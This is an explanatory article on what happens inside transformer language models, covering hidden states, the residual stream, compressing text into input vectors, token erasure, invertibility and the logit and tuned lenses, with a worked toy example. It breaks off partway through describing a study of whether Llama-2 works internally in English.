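# Hidden representations, prompt optimisation in embedding space, and whether language models think in tokens

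## What happens between a token going in and a token coming out

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with additional training, and almost all of them use a design from 2017 called the transformer. A transformer takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In between, it does arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and most of these vectors don't correspond to any token.

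Even so, people commonly say that language models "think in tokens". The phrase seems natural because a chatbot produces its answer one token at a time, and many recent models write out pages of reasoning first. But it has at least four meanings, and a finding that refutes one may not affect the others. Working out which findings bear on which meaning requires a rough understanding of how a model works, which a three-word example sentence is enough to illustrate.

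### From text to vectors

Before a model can continue the text "the cat" with "sat", a separate program called the tokeniser splits the text into pieces from the model's vocabulary, which is a list of tokens, and replaces each piece with its number in the list. These numbers are only labels, so token 4,000 is not twice token 2,000. Common words usually have their own token, often including the preceding space, so "cat" with a space before it and "cat" without one are different tokens. The tokeniser splits a rare word into several pieces. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026); Meta's Llama 3 models have 128,256.

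The network first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix $W_E$, which holds one learned vector per token, called the token embedding. Textbooks often write this lookup as multiplying the matrix by a list that has a one at the token's number and zeros everywhere else, but real programs read the entry directly. The network applies a second matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, at the end. In the notation of *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025), with $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $D$ numbers in each vector, $W_E$ has the shape $D \times V$ and $W_U$ the shape $V \times D$.

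In large models $D$ runs to thousands. A toy model with three tokens and $D = 2$ goes through the same steps:

| Token | Embedding (input) | Row of the unembedding (output) |
|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1) | (−1, 0.5) |
| sat | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |

The text "the cat" becomes two vectors, (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second. Real models also encode word order, either by adding a position vector here or by adjusting the attention step below, but the toy model leaves that out.

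### What the layers add

From here on the model keeps one running vector at each position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the plain sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far:

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the position, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the attention part of layer $l$ adds there, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the feed-forward part adds. The sum after a given layer is the hidden state at that position. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to the stream, which does no processing of its own.

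Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and a head computes

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \text{output at } i = W_O\, r_i .$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much position $i$ draws from each position $j$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by one matrix to get a "query" and each $x_j$ by another to get a "key", takes the dot product of the query with every key, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each position can draw only from itself and earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine where the head draws from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately determine what it carries over.

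Suppose the toy model has one attention head, its attention scores are equal, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ leave vectors unchanged. The head then outputs ½ (1, 0) + ½ (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5) at the second position. This point is halfway between the embeddings of "the" and "cat", and no token has that embedding. Adding it to the residual stream gives (0.5, 1.5).

The feed-forward part takes the vector at each position separately, projects it into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) explains that this part cannot carry anything from one position to another, although it holds the vast majority of a transformer's parameters. The toy model has a single feed-forward neuron, which subtracts the first number from the second, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds (0.5, 0.5)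 times the result to the vector. For (0.5, 1.5), the difference is 1, so the vector becomes (1, 2). At the first position, the head has only "the" to draw on and the sum is (2, 0). The difference is −2, so the neuron adds nothing.

A real model repeats this many times (GPT-3 has 96 layers), changing the vector at each position. According to the general account of transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the token at that position at the first layer, and by the last layer the next token can be computed from it.

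### From a vector back to a token

To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by $W_U$. The result is one score, or logit, per token, and each score is the dot product of the vector with that token's row. For (1, 2) the toy model gives "the" a score of 1, "cat" 0 and "sat" 3. The softmax function turns scores $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

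With the temperature $T$ at 1, "the" has a probability of 11.4 per cent, "cat" 4.2 and "sat" 84.4. The program draws a token at random with these probabilities, so it will most likely draw "sat". A lower temperature would make the most probable token even more likely.

The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its final vector with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The highest score need not go to the token whose embedding is nearest to the final vector, because the dot product depends on direction and length, and because the unembedding is a different matrix from the embedding. In the example, the embedding nearest to (1, 2) belongs to "cat", and "sat" is the furthest away of the three. Elhage and colleagues warn against treating the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding. Their example is a transformer with no layers, which computes only $W_U W_E$. The best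 it can do is give each token the scores of its likely successors, so that "Barack" leads to "Obama" rather than back to "Barack".

The drawn token joins the text and the process starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the token sequence so far, $M$ is the whole model together with the draw, and $\oplus$ means appending. In the toy model, "sat" enters at the third position as (−1, −1). The vector that led to it was (1, 2), but any other vector that led to "sat" would have come back as the same (−1, −1), so the draw discards how close the tokens' scores were, along with everything else in the final vector.

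The lookup table can never produce the halfway point between "the" and "cat", (0.5, 0.5), but every later operation accepts it if we skip the lookup and input it directly. With only one vector in the input, attention adds that vector to itself and makes (1, 1). The neuron adds nothing, and the scores are 1, −0.5 and 2. The toy model's scores are 2, −2 and 2 for "the" alone and 1, 0.5 and 4 for "cat" alone, which average to 1.5, −0.75 and 3. The halfway point's scores differ from this average because the neuron activates for "cat" but not for the other two inputs. A real model has a great many such nonlinearities.

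### Three things people call a token

The literature uses "token" to mean a vocabulary item, a position in the sequence, or the vector at that position. In the text "the cat the", the vocabulary item "the" fills the first and third positions, and both start with the vector (1, 0). After the toy layer, the hidden state is (2, 0) at the first position and about (1.67, 0.33) at the third, because the third also includes information from "cat".

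Writers commonly use "token" for a position or a hidden state as well as for a vocabulary item. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes that "token embeddings" are sometimes called the residual stream, and *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses "latent tokens" for compressed vectors that come from no vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues write of the residual stream "of one token", meaning a position. They object to calling the later vectors embeddings, because part of their space often holds information about tokens at other positions. It is safest to keep "token" for the vocabulary item and to say "position" and "hidden state" for the other two.

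### What passes from one position to the next

Attention lets each step of generation use the vectors computed at earlier positions, as well as the tokens a chatbot's user sees. If the toy model had a second layer, its head at the third position would draw on (1, 2) from the second position. That vector already contains a contribution from "the" and the output of the neuron, neither of which is in the emitted text.

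*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) works through a small case. A first head copies information from one position to a second, and does the same for another pair of positions. A second head then copies from one of the receiving positions to the other. The resulting vector is a sum of four token embeddings and four position embeddings, each transformed by the matrices of any heads that copied it. One of the token embeddings arrived in two steps, because the first head had copied it into the hidden state that the second head then copied.

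Levy and colleagues appear to contradict this. They say that only the token sequence carries information from one cycle of generation to the next. They concede that programs cache the keys and values of earlier positions, but say this only saves time, because the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens.

Both accounts are correct. With the weights fixed, the tokens up to a position determine every hidden state there, so deleting the cache and running the model again produces the same vectors. But a hidden state can hold an intermediate result that isn't written anywhere in the text, just as two long numbers determine their product without displaying it, and later positions can use that result.

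However, a result computed in the upper layers can return to the lower layers only if the model emits a token and takes it back in as input. An attention head in layer 10 uses what earlier positions held at the start of layer 10, not what they held after layer 50, so attention cannot carry a result from the upper layers at one position to the lower layers at the next. Levy and colleagues therefore treat written reasoning as a way to spread a computation over many passes when no single pass is deep enough. They cite theoretical work showing that, for specific constructions, accumulating tokens formally increases what a transformer can compute. Some designs change this step by feeding back a vector, called a continuous thought, instead of the sampled token.

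### How much a vector can hold

In theory, the link carries little information. A choice among $V$ equally likely tokens carries $\log_2 V$ bits, which is just under 17 for a vocabulary of 128,000. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gives about the same figure for a vocabulary of 150,000, since the logarithm grows slowly. A token in running text carries less, because some words are far likelier than others. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes 65,536 bits to store, as many as about 3,860 tokens carry at just under 17 bits each.

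Identifying the token takes up little of that space. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) replaced the learned table in a small model with fixed codes. Each code was the number of one of the model's 65,536 tokens, written as sixteen zeros and ones and repeated 64 times to fill the vector. On held-out text, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts (lower is better), averaged 2.36 over three training runs, against 2.44 with the learned table. The gap is no larger than the spread between runs, and all the models scored near chance on several standard tests, so Bochkov claims neither an advantage nor equivalence. Still, the model was able to learn from sixteen bits per token. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in ordinary models also mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, leaving the rest for what the layers add.

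But a vector's usable capacity can be smaller than its storage size. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* gives the capacity as $d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$ bits, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that effectively vary and $B$ is the number of distinguishable values in each. The formula assumes every combination of values can occur. It gives 65,536 bits if all 4,096 coordinates effectively vary and all sixteen bits of each are usable. With only 500 such coordinates and sixteen distinguishable values in each, the capacity would be 2,000 bits.

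Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can recover from a single input vector. They kept the model fixed and adjusted the vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B they reached 1,568 tokens of book text at 99 per cent accuracy, and 792 tokens of randomly drawn words. To exclude what the model could have guessed without the vector, they measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 for random words. These figures are close, which suggests that the limit depends on the model rather than the text. It is roughly 7 per cent of the vector's 65,536 bits.

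Even this reading is generous, because the 99 per cent came from a test in which the model received the correct preceding tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that when such a model has to continue from its own output, one mistake at the first or second token ruins everything after it. They lengthened the text one token at a time, accepting only perfect reproduction, and still packed about 1,440 tokens on average into one vector for Llama-3.1-8B. Although the model could reproduce the text from such a vector, placing the vector before a multiple-choice question lowered its accuracy, even when the original text was still in the prompt. When the model had to write its answers freely, it lost almost all ability to answer.

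### Adjusting the input while the weights stay fixed

Kuratov and colleagues found their vectors by gradient descent, the same method that trains a model in the first place. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so one takes a small step the opposite way, recomputes, and repeats. In ordinary training the quantities that move are the model's weights. One can equally freeze the weights and move an input vector $e$:

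$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\, \nabla_e \mathcal{L}(e), \qquad \mathcal{L}(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid e, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the text that the model should produce. In the toy model, with (0.5, 0.5) as the only input and "sat" as the target, one step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves the vector to about (0.52, 0.56) and raises the probability of "sat" from 69 to 72 per cent. Nothing pulls the vector towards a token embedding, and it will hardly ever land on one. The method cannot work on tokens directly, because there is nothing between token 4,000 and token 4,001 for a small step to reach. Soft prompts, short sequences of input vectors that steer a model towards a task, come from this procedure.

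### Four claims in one phrase

"Models think in tokens" can now mean any of the following.

- The medium claim: a model's internal computation operates on tokens. Intermediate steps that took in and gave out vocabulary items would support it, and intermediate vectors that match no token, but on which the output depends, would refute it.
- The format claim: hidden states are vectors, but vectors organised around vocabulary items. It gains support if researchers can break hidden states down into words and change a model's behaviour predictably by editing those words, and it loses support if much of what drives behaviour has no such connection to single tokens.
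- The trace claim: the reasoning that fixes the answer is contained in the written tokens. It predicts that altering the written steps will alter the answer to match; answers that stay put, or that depend on something the steps never mention, count against it.
- The input claim: a model can make use only of inputs that tokens could express. The failure of every off-vocabulary vector to do more than some word prompt could do would speak for it, and a single vector that reliably produced useful behaviour beyond the reach of any word prompt would speak against it.

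The medium claim fails as a description of the arithmetic. The model handles vocabulary items only when it looks up embeddings at the start and draws a token at the end. In between, it multiplies, adds and applies nonlinear functions to vectors. The choice of "sat" depends on one such vector, (0.5, 1.5), which is not the embedding of any token. The tokens determine all these vectors, as Levy and colleagues stress, but this doesn't mean the model computes with tokens, just as a pocket calculator doesn't compute with keys even though the keys pressed determine its result.

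None of this affects the format claim. The vector (0.5, 1.5) is not a token, but it is half of "the" plus one and a half times "cat", and a hidden state could likewise be a blend of a few words. Being able to write the vector this way proves nothing by itself, because these two embeddings can be combined to make any two-dimensional vector. The same problem arises in full-size models, where the vocabulary has more tokens than the vectors have dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore considers only blends of a few word-linked vectors, typically no more than 25, all with positive weights. These blends accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude models, but that share doesn't measure how much they affect what a model does.

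The trace claim is about which results a model writes down. A model that computes entirely in vectors could still write out every step that determines its answer. With the same kind of arithmetic, it could instead write fluent steps while the answer depends on results it doesn't write down.

A transformer accepts any vector of the right length as input, but its weights were trained only on token embeddings, so it may not be able to use other vectors. The crammed vectors don't settle the input claim either. One vector replaced 1,568 tokens, which is a remarkable saving of space, but those tokens could have expressed the same text.

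## How token identity changes through the layers

A position's vector starts out as the embedding of one token, but by the last layer it has to produce a high score for the next token, usually a different one. Several experiments in 2024 suggested that a token's identity can fade within the first third of the layers. A 2025 theorem then seemed to prove that models never lose it.

### Assembling words from pieces

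Tokenisers often split words at points unrelated to meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer Meta model from 2023, receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model handles most such words well, so it must combine the pieces somewhere.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested at which layers a model's hidden states distinguish real words from nonwords. They collected 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They then classified the hidden state at each item's last token as word or nonword, using its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. In the first layers of Llama-2-7B this worked little better than chance, but accuracy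 climbed between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89 per cent at layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61 per cent. Those earlier tokens occur together just as often, so common combinations of tokens can't explain the 89 per cent.

Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words into smaller tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at "ts" with every entry in the embedding table to find out which word it stood for. Around layer 15 the best match was the original word more than 80 per cent of the time. When they introduced typos instead, the best match was the correctly spelled word about 40 per cent of the time.

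This comparison can't identify words that have no token of their own. For those, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the word's last token and inserted it as a single input vector in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Given vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the word's tokens in 64 per cent of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. For about 23 per cent of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words that it assembles into single vectors. But the model may have assembled some of these words and then failed to use their vectors as input in place of the usual token embeddings.

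The assembly seems to take two steps. In the first two or three layers, attention at the last piece draws heavily on the earlier pieces, then largely stops doing so. The feed-forward parts then add a vector that matches the whole word, a few layers before the hidden state does. Kaplan and colleagues report in their introduction that this happens for 85 per cent of the words they evaluated, though they found 70 per cent in their experiment with misspelt words. To test whether the hidden state depends on these additions, they split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in only about 5 per cent of layers. The hidden state then matched the word 18 per cent of the time instead of 85. Removing the same number of outputs at random made little or no difference.

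The assembled vectors are good enough to serve as new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues mapped them into embedding space and adjusted them briefly, keeping the model's weights frozen. They could then feed in a word as one vector instead of several, which shortened texts by 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model predicted 53.2 per cent of tokens correctly with the new entries and 53.5 per cent without them. Accuracy fell to 21.1 per cent when the researchers started from the average of the pieces' embeddings instead, so the vector for a word is not just an average of its pieces.

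These results support part of the format claim. Hidden states seem to be organised around words, but the list of words is longer than the model's vocabulary. Like the crammed vectors, these results don't settle the input claim.

### What happens to the pieces

Feucht and colleagues studied what happens to a word's pieces after the model has assembled the word. They trained linear probes, each a single matrix that predicts a token from a hidden state. Every layer had separate probes for the current token, each of the three tokens before it and the one after it. They tested the Llama-2-7B probes on 5,063 factual prompts about named things, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", that the model completed correctly.

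In the earliest layers, the probes recovered both the current token and the ones before it. Over the next few layers, their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of names, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", and of ordinary multi-token words, but more gradually elsewhere. For one-token names, the probes still recovered the preceding token nearly every time, so the loss seems to come from merging tokens rather than from names themselves.

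Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, and they used it to work out which groups of tokens a model treats as units. Their score for a group of $n$ tokens is

$$\psi = \frac{F_{\text{in}} - F_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}$$

$F_{\text{in}}$ is the sum of the drops in probability for tokens in the group, and $F_{\text{out}}$ is the sum for tokens before it. Each drop is how much less probability a probe assigns to the correct token at layer 9 than at layer 1. Every position in the group gives two drops, from the probes for the two preceding tokens, and the last position gives one more, from the probe for the current token. A group scores highly when the drops are large for its own tokens and small for the tokens before it. The four tokens of "northeastern" give nine drops, six for tokens inside the word and three for tokens before it. If each of the six probabilities fell by 0.6 and the other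 three stayed the same, the score would be 3.6/9, or 0.4.

Picking out the highest-scoring groups in 500 Wikipedia articles produced a list of about 1,800 for Llama-2-7B. It includes "Mediterranean", "North Dakota" and "intermittently", and about 45 per cent of the entries are multi-token words or names. But the method found fewer than 2 per cent of the multi-token words and names in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large, only a few per cent of the entries are words or names, and the list contains fragments like "game goes in extra time, if the scored". The erasure pattern is clear in both models, but it doesn't work well for compiling a lexicon.

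### Stages of processing

Word assembly takes up only part of the network. To find out what the rest does, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, altered eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. They either removed one layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy at picking the next token, and most of the damage came from changes near the two ends. Removing or moving the first layer ruined every model. In the middle, removing a layer did little harm and swapping two did even less. This makes some sense because the residual stream is a sum. Skipping a layer removes one term and leaves the others in place, though later layers then receive a slightly different input.

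From this and from measurements on 16 models in five families, they proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention heads draw mostly on nearby positions |
| Feature engineering | Work out meaning in context | Probes for a word's sense do best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn meaning into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise particular tokens' scores appear around the midpoint |
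| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower tokens' scores dominate the last few layers |

The test for the second stage was whether a probe could tell if "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences, for example one about a river and one about a robbery. The test for the fourth stage was to run blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the network made the predictions more confident than repeating an earlier one.

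Lad and colleagues say that the stage boundaries are approximate, that several stages can overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. The abstract of the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls the scheme a hypothesis, while a preprint from earlier that year called it a framework.

Later work supports a broad division between processing the input and forming the prediction. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on prompts such as "Four months from March is". Making the hidden state at "March" more like one at "May", by adding the difference between the average hidden states for the two months, changed the answer from July to September in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In the last third, this had little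 effect, but shifting the hidden state at the final position towards those that normally lead to "September" did change the answer. The experiment covers only one task, and it supports one transition rather than four separate stages.

Haim and McNamee also measured how hidden states spread out in space. They took 1,000 text passages that all ended in a full stop and compared the hidden states at that full stop. Since the token is always the same, the differences come from the context. To count the dimensions over which the hidden states vary, they used the participation ratio,

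$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. Two directions with equal variation give 2, while variations of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. The ratio rose and then fell in the early layers, and levelled off after that. It tended to be higher for ordinary text than for the same words in shuffled order, which suggests that coherent context leaves a richer trace on the full stop than a jumble does. Cheng and colleagues and Saglam and colleagues, both in 2025, had found a related pattern, according to Haim and McNamee: dimensionality peaks in the early to middle layers, and meaning then becomes easier to read with linear methods.

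In the late layers, the angle between two hidden states at different tokens also began to track how similar the model's predictions were, but the straight-line distance between them showed no stable relationship. This may be because, in the model's last step, the vector's direction determines which token scores highest, while lengthening the vector has the same effect as lowering the temperature. For example, doubling the toy model's final vector from (1, 2) to (2, 4) doubles every score, which leaves their ranking unchanged but raises the probability of "sat" from 84 to 98 per cent.

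### Whether a model can lose its input

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers are injective for all but a vanishingly small set of possible weights, meaning that two different prompts never produce exactly the same final hidden state at the last position. This seems to contradict the idea that transformers erase token identity.

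It is also surprising, because individual steps in a transformer do merge vectors. Rescaling every vector to the same length, for instance, turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into the same vector. But there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and they are scattered points. The toy model's three embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Projecting the plane onto a line merges infinitely many points, but these three stay distinct unless the line has one of three exact directions. Projecting onto the diagonal through (1, 1) sends "the" and "cat" to the same point, but turning the line by any tiny amount separates them.

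The proof makes the same argument about weights. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the prompts, for example by making one attention head draw almost entirely on the first token that differs. Weights drawn at random therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same final hidden state. The researchers also show that this probability stays zero after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

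A search for collisions in real models, where two different prompts produce the same representation, found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between representations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.129 halfway through the layers, far above the collision threshold of one millionth.

However, the theorem assumes exact real numbers, and computers store rounded ones. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can encode only about 3,860 arbitrary tokens, so there are more possible sequences of 4,000 tokens than there are vectors, and some sequences must share a vector. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, so a search through real texts may never find two that share a vector.

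Nikolaou and colleagues also show how to recover a prompt from its hidden states. Their algorithm, SIPIT, starts at the first position and runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the hidden state there, then moves on to the next position. It recovered 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without an error, taking 28 seconds each on average. SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position, and for a twenty-token prompt it tries at most 20 × 50,257 candidates, or about a million. If only the last position's hidden state were available, an exhaustive search would have to cover around $10^{94}$ prompts. They leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

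According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), language models are not strictly invertible, and an input vector constructed to reproduce a model's output may look nothing like the original input. They are invertible if only language is allowed as input, but the paper's working definition of invertibility also requires that the inverse can be found in practice.

### Present, readable and used

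The theorem and the probe results are about different properties. Information is present in a hidden state if different values of it always lead to different hidden states. It is readable if a simple method, such as a linear probe, can recover it. The model uses it if changing it in the hidden state changes the output. Feucht and colleagues found that the pieces of a word stop being readable to a linear probe, but Nikolaou and colleagues proved that they remain present.

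Suppose Llama-2-7B receives "The capital of France is", with "France" split into "Fr" and "ance". Kaplan and colleagues ran prompts like this with many country names. The hidden state at "ance" could contain information about the pieces and about the country.

Every layer contains information about both the tokens and the country they name. A prompt with the name split into several tokens differs from one with the single token "France", so the theorem implies that their hidden states differ too. The country is also present because it can be determined from the tokens.

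The piece "ance" and the country become readable at different depths. A linear probe can identify "ance" in the first layers, but if this name behaves like those that Feucht and colleagues tested, it largely can't by layer 9. The country is hard to identify at first, but from about layer 8, the best match in the embedding table is usually the whole word.

The model clearly relies on the feed-forward outputs that match the country's name. When Kaplan and colleagues removed them, correct answers fell from 88 to 41 per cent. Removing the same number of outputs at random lowered correct answers only to 74 per cent, so most of the loss came from removing the name. Splitting the name matters much less. The model got 95 per cent right with whole names, compared with 88 per cent with split ones. The hidden state still depends on whether the name was split, but this rarely changes the answer.

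"Erasure" is therefore too strong a word for what happens to the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test also suggests this, since single vectors from layers 5 to 7 of the same model were often enough to write out all of a word's tokens. But the vector may not keep a separate record of each piece, because a model that can tell which word it has been given could have learned which tokens spell it.

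Information that can be read from a hidden state may also fail to give control over the output. Haim and McNamee repeated their months experiment but changed only the direction of each hidden state, not its length. This still changed the answer when they did it at the final position in the late layers, but it failed at the month itself in every layer. They conclude that the directions of early hidden states carry readable structure that can't be used to steer the prediction. That conclusion may be too strong, because the two experiments differed in another way. The first added to the existing vector and kept the rest of its contents, whereas the second replaced the whole direction with an average one and may have destroyed other information the model needed.

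## Reading hidden states as words

A linear probe finds only what researchers train it to find. The logit lens, a method from 2020, needs no training because it reuses the model's own last step. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer, treats it as the final one, and returns the tokens that the model would then predict. These tokens are often words that fit the text, but that does not by itself show that the hidden states consist of words.

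### Taking the last step early

Before a typical model multiplies its final vector by the unembedding matrix, it normalises the vector, which means rescaling it to a standard size. The logit lens does the same to a hidden state $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, multiplies the result by $W_U$ and ranks the tokens by score. Compare it with what the model itself computes:

$$\text{lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell) \qquad\qquad \text{model: } W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} f_k\Big)$$

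Here $f_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens replaces everything the remaining layers would add with zero.

The toy model has no normalisation, so suppose that it now divides each final vector by its root mean square. After the attention step, the vector at "cat" is (0.5, 1.5), and its root mean square is $\sqrt{(0.25+2.25)/2}$, or about 1.12. Dividing gives (0.45, 1.34). The scores are then 0.45 for "the", 0.22 for "cat" and 1.79 for "sat", and the softmax turns them into the middle row of this table:

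| Vector at the second position | "the" | "cat" | "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, (0, 1) | 14.0% | 28.4% | 57.6% |
| After attention, (0.5, 1.5) | 17.8% | 14.2% | 68.0% |
| After the neuron, (1, 2) | 19.7% | 10.5% | 69.8% |

"Sat" ranks first from the start, and attention moves "cat" from second place to last. The rankings in GPT-2 also move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer.

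### When the coordinates don't match

The lens works only if a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, so that a given direction favours the same tokens in both. This is plausible because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but it isn't guaranteed. If the toy model's attention step also reversed the sign of both numbers, and the later steps accounted for this and reversed them back, the model's predictions would stay the same. But the lens would read (−0.5, −1.5) and rank the tokens in the opposite order, with "cat" first.

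Reading hidden states as words is most likely to go wrong in the early layers, because the model is still assembling words there, whereas the unembedding scores candidates for the next token. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, therefore uses only the last ten layers, and explains that training never fits the earlier hidden states to the unembedding.

Belrose and colleagues found that the further apart two layers are, the more their hidden states differ in how they vary, often with a sharp change at the end of the network. In some models this ruins the logit lens readings. On a sample text, the logit lens returned nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible continuation.

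The lens also favours some tokens over others regardless of the text. Averaged over a large sample, it should give each token about the same probability as the model does, but in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was off by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A change in the ranking between two layers may therefore reflect this bias rather than the model's computation.

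### Fitting a translator to each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced to fix these problems, converts the hidden state before decoding it:

$$\text{tuned lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$, which converts that layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and its own vector $b_\ell$, which can account for what the remaining layers add on average. In the toy model with reversed signs, an $A_\ell$ that multiplies everything by −1 would restore the original ranking.

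To find $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, Belrose and colleagues froze the model, ran it on ordinary text and used gradient descent to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)},$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution over tokens and $q_\ell$ is the lens's. The divergence is zero when the two match. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the true next token, the lens has no incentive to learn things that the model doesn't know. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and it predicted text better across the models tested.

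Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the same information as the lens. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens's output, then erased each one from the model by setting it to its average value. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's (a rank correlation of 0.89), and none had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

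However, a tuned lens learns to predict the model's final answer, so it can hide the intermediate steps. Suppose a model translating into Chinese passes through a state that favours the English word "flower". Training teaches the lens to read that state as "花", the Chinese word the model eventually writes, so the English step disappears. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) rejected the tuned lens for this reason in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) also rejected it in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, because they wanted to know how close a hidden state already is to the answer, not what it would become after more processing.

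Tuned lenses are still useful despite this objection. The translator can only apply a fixed linear map and add a fixed vector, so if it gets the answer right for many different prompts, the answer must already be readable from the hidden state by that simple operation. But we can't tell from this what form the answer has taken at that point.

### A detour through English

Meta trained Llama-2 on text that was 89.7 per cent English and only 0.13 per cent Chinese. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether the model works in English internally when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. In their translation task, the prompt gave four words in, say, French with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word to translate, such as "fleur". In the cloze task, the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence such as (in translation) "A '___' is used to play sports like soccer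 and basketball." The 139 Chinese answers were all single tokens with single-token English equivalents, so the researchers could read both probabilities directly.

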